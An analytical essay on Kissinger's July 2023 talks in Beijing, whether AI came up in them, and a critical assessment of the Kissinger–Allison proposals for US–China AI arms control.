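Kissinger met Wang Yi, the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, on 19 July. Much of their conversation was about Taiwan. Wang said that Washington should openly oppose Taiwanese independence and that nobody could transform or contain China. He added that American policy needed Kissinger's diplomatic wisdom and Nixon's political courage. Kissinger replied that he did not expect the United States to betray the commitment on Taiwan it made in the Shanghai Communiqué, the joint statement from Nixon's 1972 visit. *Wang Yi meets Kissinger, saying US’ China policy needs Kissinger’s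 diplomatic wisdom* (Global Times, 2023) reports in its last line that the two men also discussed AI and the war in Ukraine.

Xi received Kissinger on 20 July in Villa No. 5 of the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse, where Kissinger had met Zhou in 1971. Wang Yi also attended. The official English summary, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention AI. According to the summary, Xi remarked on "the two 100s", Kissinger's age and his more than one hundred visits to China. He said the two countries were again at a crossroads, as they had been 52 years earlier, and that China was willing to discuss with the United States how they could get along. He hoped that Kissinger and other far-sighted Americans would help bring relations back on track. Kissinger thanked Xi for the choice of villa and said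 it was important to keep to the principles of the Shanghai Communiqué and to understand how much the one-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, mattered to his hosts.

### Whether he discussed AI with Xi

Chinese accounts of the same meeting do not all mention AI. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, listed AI, Taiwan and Ukraine among the subjects Kissinger discussed with Wang Yi. *Senior Chinese diplomat meets with Henry Kissinger* (2023), the English report of that conversation from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither AI nor Ukraine. Xinhua's Chinese report on the Xi meeting, *习近平会见美国前国务卿基辛格* (2023), closely matches the foreign ministry's English version and does not mention AI either.

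| Meeting | Published account | AI mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu, 18 July | Defense ministry, reported by Jiang | No |
| Wang Yi, 19 July | Global Times | Yes, with Ukraine |
| Wang Yi, 19 July | Caixin Global | Yes, with Taiwan and Ukraine |
| Wang Yi, 19 July | Xinhua, in English | No |
| Xi Jinping, 20 July | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in English | No |
| Xi Jinping, 20 July | Xinhua, in Chinese | No |

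Global Times and Caixin Global probably relied on the same official summary of the Wang meeting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. Still, a Chinese outlet had no obvious reason to invent the subject, so it is reasonable to accept that the two men talked about AI. Neither report includes what they said about it. They may have discussed limits on military AI or spoken only briefly about the technology in general.

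The accounts of the Xi meeting don't mention AI, but that is poor evidence that the subject never came up. Governments write readouts to publicize their positions, and they leave out whatever does not help. Xinhua left AI out of its report on one meeting where, according to other Chinese accounts, the participants discussed it. A month earlier, Xi had talked about the rise of AI with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in Beijing and said he welcomed American companies bringing their AI technology to China, according to two people familiar with the conversation cited in Reuters' *China's Xi tells Bill Gates he welcomes US AI tech in China*. Chinese state media had not reported this part of the conversation, and Gates had left it out of his post about the trip.

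A readout mainly shows what a government wanted to announce. If Xi had agreed to explore limits on AI, or had wanted Washington to know he was interested, his officials could easily have added a line saying so. They had allowed such a line about Wang Yi the day before. The omission suggests that Xi had made no decision about AI that he wanted to publicize. He may still have listened to an argument about it and kept his answer to himself.

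The circumstances make such a conversation likely. Kissinger had been calling for an American–Chinese dialogue on AI for two years, and Chinese acquaintances were used to hearing about it from him. The retired general Yao Yunzhu told the 2024 memorial dinner in Beijing that Kissinger, in his later years, often spoke to her of his growing concern about AI, especially its military uses, according to the remarks that CISS published. After raising the subject with Wang Yi, he would have had little reason not to raise it with the one person in China who could act on it.

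What Kissinger told Xi about AI has to be inferred, because there is no known first-hand account from him or his closest colleagues, though one may exist in private papers. In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, Graham Allison recalls that he and Kissinger urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI arms control seriously. He also writes of Kissinger's "some satisfaction" when the presidents agreed to set up talks on AI, but that was in November 2023, after the Beijing visit. Eric Schmidt's *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a TIME essay published on the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, explains Kissinger's fears about the technology but does not describe the Beijing meetings. There is also no known account of them from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who wrote Kissinger's last book with him and Schmidt.

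Joshua Cooper Ramo, who had been co-chief executive of Kissinger's consulting firm and had worked with him for 20 years, came closest to the subject at the 2024 dinner. He told the guests that a collapse of world order, together with new risks such as AI weapons and uncontrolled nuclear proliferation, was a greater threat to each country than the other country was. Kissinger himself had said in his Economist interview that the greatest danger came from the two countries. Ramo was summarizing the message of Kissinger's last 15 years in his own words, and he did not say whether Xi had heard it.

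### How Washington responded

The Biden administration distanced itself from the trip but did not condemn it. A reporter at the State Department asked whether it was a problem for an American to meet an official under US sanctions. Miller answered that, as he understood it, a meeting did not violate the sanctions, and that Austin could properly meet Li too. He knew of no plans for Kissinger to brief the department but said a briefing would not surprise him, since Kissinger had often given one after earlier trips.

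John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, was more openly annoyed on 20 July, calling it "unfortunate" that a private citizen could talk to China's defense minister when the US government could not (Dhaka Tribune, *White House regrets Kissinger had better access in Beijing*, 2023). Kirby said the administration wanted to restore military communication because the risk of miscalculation was higher without it. But he said officials looked forward to hearing what Kissinger had learned.

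China's leaders presumably expected him to report back. One of the South China Morning Post's sources said that both sides wanted him to convey his view of Chinese thinking to Washington. But his standing in Washington was weaker than his welcome in Beijing suggested. He had said the previous year that Biden had not contacted him since taking office, although every president since Nixon had invited him to the White House, according to Bloomberg's *China enlists Kissinger to translate as US talks hit brick wall*. He had also criticized the administration for opening its talks with Beijing by listing China's misdeeds. Officials might well listen to him politely but discount what he told them.

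### An old friend's uses

Many observers thought that Beijing was using Kissinger to carry its own message. Xi had met Gates and Kissinger, but of the senior American officials who visited that summer, he had met only Blinken, and not Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen or Kerry. *Frustrated by Biden, China courts old friends like Kissinger*, by Pierson, Wang and Wong, quotes Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, as saying, "This looks very much like a deliberate Chinese strategy". He thought China was courting people who had a stake in its economy and in good relations, and who might change minds in Washington. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, thought the welcome reflected anxiety that people who thought like Kissinger were becoming rare in Washington. Beijing hardly hid its purpose, and the headline of Wu (2023), *Wang meets Kissinger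 as Kerry wraps up China visit*, continued, "Beijing delivers clear message to Washington".

The meeting with Li was especially useful to China. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Bloomberg that it symbolized Beijing's claim that American policy was to blame for the lack of military contact. In Beijing's view, Li's willingness to meet a reasonable American showed that the fault lay with the US government, which had sanctioned him.

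Others doubted that Kissinger could do much for either side. *What Xi's meeting with 'old friend' Kissinger says about US-China relations* (Tsui, 2023) quotes James Zimmerman, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing, who called the visit "nostalgia at best". The Chinese commentator Zhou Zhixing wanted Beijing to listen to younger American experts, many of whom speak Chinese and have worked in China, but he said China had no comparable group of young people to talk to them. The American political scientist Daniel Drezner had written in May that Kissinger's real discovery was how to make money from a career in public service. Kissinger's consulting firm advised companies with interests in China, so he had commercial as well as political reasons to want the relationship to recover.

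There was nevertheless a good case for a private channel. The BBC pointed out that Kissinger could speak more frankly than an official and meet Li without much controversy. Official contact between the armed forces was very poor that July. Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China’s top diplomat as Kerry wraps up climate talks* reported that the American admiral in charge of the Indo-Pacific region said his Chinese counterparts had ignored or declined his approaches, including an invitation to a conference in Fiji. AI arms control also suited an unofficial visitor. Kissinger could ask what Beijing might be willing to discuss without committing Washington to anything, and Wang Yi could answer without making an offer. Officials would have found this harder while they were arguing over sanctions and chips.

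Neither government could check what the other had told Kissinger. Each had to trust his memory and judgment, even though he advocated closer relations and had a proposal of his own. An informal channel like this can establish whether official talks are worth trying, but it can't replace them.

Wen-ti Sung, a political scientist at the Australian National University, told the BBC that China might make token gestures after the visit, partly to raise Kissinger's standing, but would keep pursuing its own interests. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, agreed that such visits did not alter the basic relationship. In China Daily's *Meetings with Kissinger show willingness to talk* (2023), he reported Kissinger's fear that the two countries could slide into war within five to ten years. Zheng did not expect this, but he conceded that Western history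 gave Kissinger reason to fear it.

The connection with Li did not last, because China removed him from office on 24 October 2023, along with the former foreign minister, Qin Gang (DW, *李尚福、秦刚双双被免职 中国国务委员仅剩三人*, 2023).

### New York, October 2023

After his return, Kissinger continued to discuss AI with Chinese visitors. On 11 October, in his New York office, he met Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar of American policy at Peking University whom he knew well. Kissinger had given Wang a copy of his new book on AI at a meeting in the same office in March 2022, according to *Former U.S. Secretary of State Dr. Henry Kissinger Met with Prof. Wang* (Wang, 2022).

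Wang described the October conversation in a tribute after Kissinger's death, which Peking University republished from Global Times. Kissinger had fallen twice in the previous few days, could not stand and had a bandage on his left forearm, but he was quick and lively. Apart from relations with China, he was most concerned with the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians. He also spoke fondly of his meeting with Xi, and Wang records his pleasure at returning to Villa No. 5 and at the standard of the reception. Wang does not say whether Kissinger mentioned discussing AI with Xi.

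They did talk about AI at other points. Kissinger mentioned his forthcoming *Foreign Affairs* article with Allison. He suggested that the governments and private institutions of both countries hold talks and do joint research on AI to prevent its dangers, and he offered to coordinate the American side of the unofficial talks himself. He was proposing Track II work like that of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, a more modest plan than his proposal that spring for presidential advisers. Nongovernmental talks could start without waiting for either president. They also depended more on Kissinger personally, because senior people in Beijing would take his calls.

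Wang's account of the offer is probably right in substance, though he is the only known witness who has described it. He wrote after Biden and Xi had agreed to official talks on AI, and he gave Kissinger and Allison some of the credit, so he had a reason to emphasize this part of the conversation. *Prof. Wang Jisi Meets with Dr. Henry Kissinger* (Hu, 2023), a notice written two days after the meeting by a doctoral student who was present, lists relations between the two countries, the Middle East "and other issues", but not AI. The notice is only a few sentences long, however, and could easily have left AI out. The offer fits Kissinger's earlier wish for something like the Cambridge seminars. Wang does not say whether Kissinger had money, participants or an agenda in mind, and Kissinger died seven weeks after the meeting.

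Kissinger gave his last public speech on 24 October, at the annual dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, where he was being honored for his work on the relationship. Wang Boming, a Chinese magazine editor who was there, recalled the speech at the memorial dinner a year later. Wang described it as being about U.S.-China relations and did not mention AI.

The next day, several Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that had just ended in New York visited Kissinger at his office and talked with him for more than an hour. Da Wei, the director of CISS, was among them and described the visit at the same memorial dinner. Zhu Min, an economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, asked first about the Middle East. Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College, then asked about AI and international relations. Xue also chaired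 an expert committee that advised the Chinese government on AI governance, so he was well placed to pass on what he heard.

Da Wei asked Kissinger about the future of US–China relations and recalled that he answered for 10 to 15 minutes. Kissinger thought the two countries' leaders were right to be steadying relations, and said that events in the Middle East might have gone differently if relations had been stable. He said the two countries would need a fourth joint communiqué in the long run, after those of 1972, 1979 and 1982. Da Wei did not say whether Kissinger wanted it to cover AI, or how Kissinger answered Xue.

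## The October 2023 article and what it proposed

*Foreign Affairs* published *The Path to AI Arms Control* on 13 October 2023, two days after Kissinger mentioned it to Wang Jisi in New York. His co-author, Graham Allison, was the founding dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and had been an assistant secretary of defense under President Clinton. He was known for a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis and for *Destined for War*, a book about whether the United States and China could avoid war. Roughly half of the article is nuclear history. The rest is proposals, ranging from study groups inside companies to a world agency. The most immediate was for Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI.

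### Acting before anyone knows the odds

Kissinger and Allison begin by asking whether machines with superhuman abilities will threaten humanity's position and whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. They also ask whether AI will end governments' monopoly on mass violence, or let a few people make viruses that kill on the scale of a great power's weapons. They write that nobody can answer these questions with confidence. But after two years of discussing them with a group of technology leaders, whom they do not name, they concluded that governments must act at once and revise their measures as they learn more.

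Kissinger and Allison give no probability of catastrophe. Their argument depends only on the harm being potentially enormous and on governments giving up little by taking the early steps. It is therefore much stronger for some measures than for others. Governments can drop a commission or a conversation between two presidents if the danger turns out to be small, but a government that gave up a military technology on the same evidence might regret it badly. Most of what Kissinger and Allison want done soon would require little sacrifice, so uncertainty is not much of an objection to it. They would need better evidence to justify binding limits on weapons.

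Their next premise is that even deadly enemies in the nuclear age found "islands of shared interests". Allison explained the reasoning more exactly in *The National Insecurity of AI*, a 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum of former officials and business leaders. Each superpower would have liked to be the only nuclear power, but it preferred two nuclear powers to several. So once both had the bomb, both gained by keeping it from everyone else.

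Each also wanted the other to keep its weapons under tight control. The United States developed permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from activating a weapon without the right codes. It hoped Soviet weapons had locks too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on Moscow's orders. According to the 2023 article, the two governments therefore described their security practices to each other. The same reasoning applies to AI, although the article only implies this. If a terrorist in China used AI to design a virus, it would spread to other countries.

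Kissinger and Allison say that the superpowers found such interests even before mutual assured destruction, when each was still trying to get ahead. This matters for AI because no comparable stalemate exists. Their evidence is thin. They mention the ban on atmospheric tests and informal understandings about surveillance, but the test ban came in 1963, a year after the intelligence estimate they cite of 62 million American deaths. By then each side's weapons had badly frightened the other. In 2023 neither Washington nor Beijing had been through an AI disaster or a near miss, so Kissinger and Allison were asking both governments to act from foresight, without the fear that had motivated the superpowers.

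Kissinger and Allison argue for haste on the grounds that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. While that lasted, the two governments had what Kissinger and Allison call "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines that would cover all of the most dangerous work.

### How AI differs from the bomb

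The authors deny that AI is "simply a second chapter of the nuclear age". They consider its differences from nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, and they discuss three of those differences.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. In 2023, scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller companies were far ahead of any comparable government effort. Kissinger and Allison were certain that these companies, which were competing fiercely, would give too little weight to national interests. Nixon could order the armed forces to comply with SALT I, but a president who promised Xi that no American company would release a certain kind of model would probably need a new law to make the companies comply. This helps explain why several of the article's proposals concern the United States alone.

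AI is also digital, whereas nuclear weapons are physical objects that others can count. Kissinger and Allison observe that Cold War limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. But the main advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and it is hard to see where they are applied. By their own account, AI lacks the condition that made the earlier limits possible, and they do not say what might replace it.

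Finally, AI advances and spreads too quickly for long negotiations. The Nonproliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and SALT I came 27 years after. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints before each society built AI into its security structure and before machines began to set their own objectives. They wrote that some experts expected machines to do this within five years. The short timeline is a good reason to begin with a conversation, which two leaders can arrange in weeks. But a conversation does not bind anyone, and Kissinger and Allison do not explain how the two governments would move from talks to binding restraints in time.

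### The pause, the shutdown and the world regulator

Kissinger and Allison reject three much stronger proposals from earlier that year, which they attribute to Elon Musk (a six-month pause in AI development), the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (abolishing AI), and the psychologist Gary Marcus (control by a global governmental body). They argue that all three repeat failed plans from the nuclear era, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, although the United States had promised to protect them.

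Allison's 2024 paper quotes the sentence about great powers as Kissinger's. The rule it states has at least one partial exception. In November 1969, after a review that Kissinger had ordered, Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. However, the United States had already developed such weapons and could rely on nuclear ones to deter an attack. A great power would lose far more by giving up AI, so the rule is probably a good guide in this case.

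The three proposals less clearly break the rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that Musk signed, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not call for a pause in other AI development, and it called for a government moratorium only if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. A voluntary pause by companies does not reduce any state's sovereignty. Had Washington and Beijing negotiated such a pause, it would have resembled SALT I, which froze missile launchers for five years. A better objection is that Chinese laboratories could have used the six months to catch up, much as the Soviet Union would have done under its own 1970 proposal on multiple warheads. Another is that the letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it.

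The sovereignty objection is much stronger against *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an essay in TIME. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lower the cap over the years and track every sale of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data center in a country that had never joined the agreement. "Abolish" is slightly too strong, because training below the cap would remain legal. But Yudkowsky was asking states to accept an authority at least as intrusive as the one the Soviet Union refused in 1946, and he wrote that allied nuclear powers should run some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt.

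Marcus's proposal was milder than Kissinger and Allison suggest. Marcus and Reuel (2023), in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an essay for The Economist, called for a neutral nonprofit agency with support from governments, large companies, universities and the public. It would bring experts together and develop tools, for example to audit AI systems or measure misinformation. As precedents they offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members make their own laws but take advice from a global body, but they had not chosen between the two. A few weeks later, Marcus repeated the proposal in the same terms in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, where he also recalled that he had endorsed the pause letter despite some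 concerns about its details.

### From company study groups to a world agency

Kissinger and Allison's own proposals start small and widen.

| Level | Proposal | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | A group in each leading company to analyze the human and geopolitical effects of its AI work | At once |
| United States | A national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of computing capacity and stress tests before release | At once |
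| United States and China | A private conversation between Biden and Xi, then a joint advisory group | Around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023 |
| Countries with advanced AI programs | Dialogue among scientists, formal negotiations, an international framework and an agency like the IAEA | Later |

The American commission would consist of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and intelligence. The article praises companies for writing their own safety guidelines and welcomes the pledge seven of them made at the White House in July. But it also calls for mandatory rules, which makes sense if competition leads companies to neglect national interests.

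Kissinger and Allison give two examples of such rules. The government would continuously assess the computing capacity needed to train models such as GPT-4, and companies would stress test each new model for extreme risks before releasing it. The pause letter had also asked for oversight of large pools of computing power, so the two documents are closer than the article implies. Testing before release is useful for a chatbot that might help someone make a virus, but it would not cover systems nobody intends to release, such as one a military builds to find submarines or one a company keeps for its own use. Those systems could matter more in a war between the United States and China.

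They suggest modeling the safety commission on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. They credit it with giving direction to the work of US military and intelligence agencies "in the AI rivalry with China". Kissinger did not expect arms control to end that rivalry, so the choice of a commission that had urged the country to compete harder was consistent with his view.

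The two presidents would discuss three questions: how each personally assessed the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent applications that could cause a catastrophe, and how it ensured that its companies were not exporting risks. These are sensible questions for a first meeting because each leader could answer without describing a weapon, which reduces the danger, raised by Kissinger in 2021, that a warning might teach an adversary something new. The question about prevention resembles the superpowers' conversations about the security of their arsenals. The question about companies concerns nonproliferation, because a company that sells or publishes a dangerous model spreads it regardless of what its government wants.

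None of the questions requires a promise. In November 2022, Kissinger had imagined Biden and Xi agreeing not to fight a high-tech war against each other, but the article omits that principle. It also omits the small teams of presidential advisers he had proposed in the spring. In place of those teams, it proposes that the presidents create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who have thought about the subject, to prepare the next round of talks. The article likens the group to Track II diplomacy, which is unofficial. A group created by two presidents would be hard to keep unofficial, and Chinese members could hardly join without their government's approval. Still, members could explore ideas without committing either side.

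The authors said they were confident that such discussions would be productive because they had already talked with "key scientists in both governments". So by October 2023 they had some contact with scientists working for the Chinese state, in addition to Kissinger's meetings with Wang Yi and Xi. They name none of them and do not say what subjects the scientists were ready to discuss. They also could not have inferred from the scientists' interest what Xi was willing to do.

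*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, described the article as a call for the two countries to establish and lead a new regime. That fits the later stages of the proposal, but that autumn Kissinger and Allison mainly wanted the two leaders to talk. Allison seems to have valued the talk for its own sake. In *Avoiding World War III*, he summed up the significance of the Biden–Xi summit that November as "two adult leaders engaging in serious, candid, private conversation" (Allison, 2023).

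The article notes that China lagged in making advanced semiconductors but does not mention the American export controls meant to keep it behind. Four days after publication, the Commerce Department tightened those controls. Xi could reasonably have asked why he should discuss the dangers of AI with a government that was trying to hold back his country's AI, and Kissinger and Allison did not suggest how Biden might answer.

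### What the two governments would limit, and how they would check

An arms control agreement has to specify what it restricts. SALT I limited missile launchers, and the 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kissinger and Allison want to prevent "the most dangerous advances and applications of AI", but don't say which ones those are. They open by asking whether AI might weaken nuclear deterrence or help people make viruses, and each question suggests a specific measure that they don't propose. The United States and China could agree that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons, as Schmidt's commission had recommended in 2021, and could adopt a common test for whether an AI system helps people make viruses.

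The 2023 article also does not explain how either government would know that the other was complying. In *The Necessity for Choice*, Kissinger had made confidence in the control arrangement a condition of any agreement, but the article proposes none between the two countries.

The proposal that Washington keep track of computing capacity does, however, contain the beginnings of one. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, estimates that training Google's Gemini Ultra took 50 billion petaFLOPs, a petaFLOP being a million billion calculations. The original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took about 7,400. Although a model is digital, training one on the newer scale requires thousands of specialized chips, large buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. Two governments that kept records of their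 domestic computing capacity could exchange those records.

Each side could estimate from the figures how much the other could train, but not what it was training or why. A fixed limit would also become looser every year, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Yudkowsky wanted his cap to fall over time for this reason. The exchange would also depend on accurate figures, so each government would need some way to find chips that the other had left out.

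Kissinger would probably have replied that the two governments had to talk before setting terms, because neither yet knew enough about the other's AI to draft a good agreement. That is a fair defense of holding a first meeting without proposing specific limits. It is a weaker defense of the later stages, where the article calls for formal negotiations and an international agency but does not describe what either would enforce.

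### An agency like the IAEA

Kissinger and Allison reject Marcus's agency on grounds of sovereignty, but end by proposing their own, modeled on the IAEA. The idea was already familiar. Marcus and Reuel had cited the same precedent in April. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea in June, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). Kissinger and Allison added a sequence, with talks between Washington and Beijing first and the agency last.

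The history of the IAEA suggests one way to reconcile their positions. The Baruch Plan would have eliminated all nuclear weapons, but the IAEA, which opened in 1957, let countries keep the ones they had. The great powers could accept the agency because its inspections mainly restricted others.

An AI agency on that pattern would inspect laboratories in, say, France or the United Arab Emirates and leave American and Chinese laboratories to their own governments. This would respect the sovereignty of the leading states, as Kissinger and Allison think any workable plan must, but it would exempt the only two countries that, in their view, could train the most advanced models. Inspecting American and Chinese laboratories would address the main danger, but it would require much the same concession that Kissinger and Allison had just called hopeless. They do not say which kind of agency they mean.

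A state that negotiates an inspection system, and can leave it, is using its sovereignty more than giving it up. The inconsistency would therefore largely disappear if the agency came at the end of such negotiations. But then Kissinger and Allison had only a small disagreement with Marcus, about timing, because Marcus and Reuel had also made their agency depend on support from governments.

OpenAI was more specific about what the agency would do. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing would come under an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. Kissinger and Allison mention no threshold, powers or members, and they do not discuss what inspectors would look for. The IAEA's inspectors keep account of uranium and plutonium, which cannot be copied the way an AI model's files can. Kissinger and Allison needed to explain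 what their agency would measure, because they had argued that AI is hard to count.

### Whether there were two AI superpowers

The claim that two countries led in AI fits the evidence from 2023 for the United States but not for China. Four months before the October article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), also in *Foreign Affairs*, reported that Chinese researchers believed their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Baidu had launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, with only prerecorded examples. Among the Chinese models they examined, Toner and her co-authors found 17 that used chips from the American company Nvidia and three that used Chinese-made chips.

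One of the three, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) expected the American lead to last and advised senators to "keep calm". He thought some studies overrated China because they counted its computer science graduates without considering the quality of their training, citing a 2020 paper by Allison and Schmidt as an example. Ding counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

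Stanford HAI's counts for 2023 also show one country far ahead of the rest. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

| Models in 2023 | United States | China | European Union and United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable machine learning models | 61 | 15 | 25 |
| Foundation models | 109 | 20 | 15 |

These measures are crude: they assign a model to a country if even one contributor works at an institution there, they may miss some Chinese models, and they do not show how capable each model was. A country could produce dozens of minor models and still be unable to train a leading one. Even so, the measures do not indicate that two countries are far ahead of all others.

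A third country, the United Arab Emirates, had also just come fairly close to the front. On 6 September the Technology Innovation Institute (2023) in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a language model open to researchers and commercial users. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) put its performance between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the task. The institute trained it through Amazon's cloud service, on as many as 4,096 chips at once. A small, rich country could therefore build a strong model by renting American computers, which counts against the idea that only two countries had the necessary skill. It also suggests that Washington could have done a good deal to limit the spread of such models without Beijing, by acting through the American companies that owned the computers.

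Kissinger and Allison's premise works better as a forecast. They conceded that China was behind in chips but thought it had what it needed "to power ahead in the immediate future". If they were right, the two governments would do well to start talking before China caught up. But with a gap of several years, the country that is behind has reason to refuse any limit that would fix it in second place, and the leader has little reason to offer one. SALT began when the Soviet Union was already catching up in missiles. The two sides can discuss risks without being equal, so the gap weakens the article's long-term plan more than its first step.

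Open models were also shortening the time in which two governments could act alone, a problem the article hardly discusses. Of the 149 foundation models that Stanford HAI counted for 2023, 98 were open, meaning that anyone could use and modify them. These included Meta's Llama 2 but not GPT-4. Meta was giving Llama 2 away legally, and Biden would have had to explain this if Xi had asked how he kept American companies from exporting risks.

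The same evidence strengthens the case for the domestic part of the program. Toner, Xiao and Ding were responding to fears that regulation would let China overtake the United States. They compared these fears to the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when American officials greatly overestimated Soviet forces. If China was years behind, Congress could impose the mandatory tests that Kissinger and Allison wanted without losing the lead to China.

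### Allison's restatement in 2024

Allison returned to the subject in a paper about a year later, after a week of discussions at the Aspen Strategy Group's summer workshop. He recommended the 2023 article as a starting point but was more doubtful in several places. He and Kissinger had said in 2023 that enough was known to begin making hard choices, but in 2024 he wrote that nobody knew how likely the extreme risks were or what to do about them. He also judged the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "more salient than the similarities", whereas he and Kissinger had called them at least as significant.

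The largest change concerns what the American government can do. Allison dismissed as "sheer fantasy" the idea that Washington might nationalize the leading AI companies. He predicted that, without a catastrophe, the government would probably have no more success in limiting AI over the coming decade than it had had with social media companies. The 2024 paper portrays the companies, which had recognized their responsibilities to humanity in 2023, as competitors for fame and fortune. If Allison was right, the earlier article's mandatory safeguards were unlikely, and so was any agreement with China that required an American president to restrain private companies. Allison does not draw that conclusion, but the 2024 paper omits the earlier proposals for a commission, stress tests and an international agency.

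Allison still favored talking to China. He reported that many American strategists thought it pointless to discuss the risks with Beijing while the United States was struggling to understand them itself. In reply, he cited nuclear nonproliferation and electronic locks on nuclear weapons. He did not mention that Biden and Xi had agreed to official talks on AI in the meantime. He was also blunter about the rivalry, and expected both countries to compete for supremacy, "whatever that means". The American national security community was almost unanimous that the United States must remain the leader in AI, he wrote, and Xi had the same ambition for China.

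Both texts end with the long peace as a source of encouragement. In 2024 Allison summarized it as 78 years without a great-power war, 78 years without the use of nuclear weapons in war, and nine nuclear states. He credited luck as well as statecraft, and recalled that Kennedy had put the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If Kennedy's estimate was anywhere near right, luck played a large part in the peace, which makes it weaker evidence that Cold War methods would work again. Allison did not expect the record to last another generation. In January 2026 he told a lunch audience at Davos that the international security order was "at greater risk of being overturned", according to Caixin's *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (2026).

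## How far the nuclear model fits AI

Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways, but others have put more weight on the differences. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, lists five in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). His government needed more than a year to agree with Beijing on one short statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that limits on AI are harder to verify and that the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. He adds that the dangers come from terrorists and AI systems themselves as well as from states, that competing private companies build the technology, and that experts disagree about how powerful it will become. He still wants the two governments to start at once, partly because the nuclear agreements also took years to devise.

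These differences would damage some agreements much more than others. A cap on the size of AI models depends heavily on verification, more than a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons does.

### Why some limits on weapons have lasted

Governments were trying to restrict new weapons long before they had nuclear ones. In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre compared the successes and failures of these attempts in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that a limit must be desirable and feasible to succeed. Governments tend to want one when a weapon seems cruel or destabilizing and gives them little military advantage. The great powers have renounced chemical weapons but kept their nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. A limit is feasible if everyone understands what it forbids, if states can obey it and check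 on one another, and if only a few states need to join.

Many attempts at arms control failed over details. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. That ended in August 1940, after German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, and Britain bombed Berlin in return. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status made little difference. States mostly kept their limits because they feared retaliation in kind.

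AI as a whole does badly on these tests because armed forces expect a great deal from it and nobody can say exactly what counts as AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to banning industrialization in the nineteenth century. But governments of that period did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. The American and Soviet treaties also show that complicated rules can work between just two countries in peacetime, which is roughly the situation Kissinger had in mind.

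### One technology for civilians and soldiers

Sullivan thinks there is a fairly straightforward line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but no such line in AI. He makes the nuclear case sound easier than it was. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and India made its 1974 nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor it had acquired for peaceful purposes. Inspectors deal with this overlap by measuring how much nuclear material a country has and how enriched it is. They can't learn from any measurement of an AI model whether its owner will use it to design medicines or weapons.

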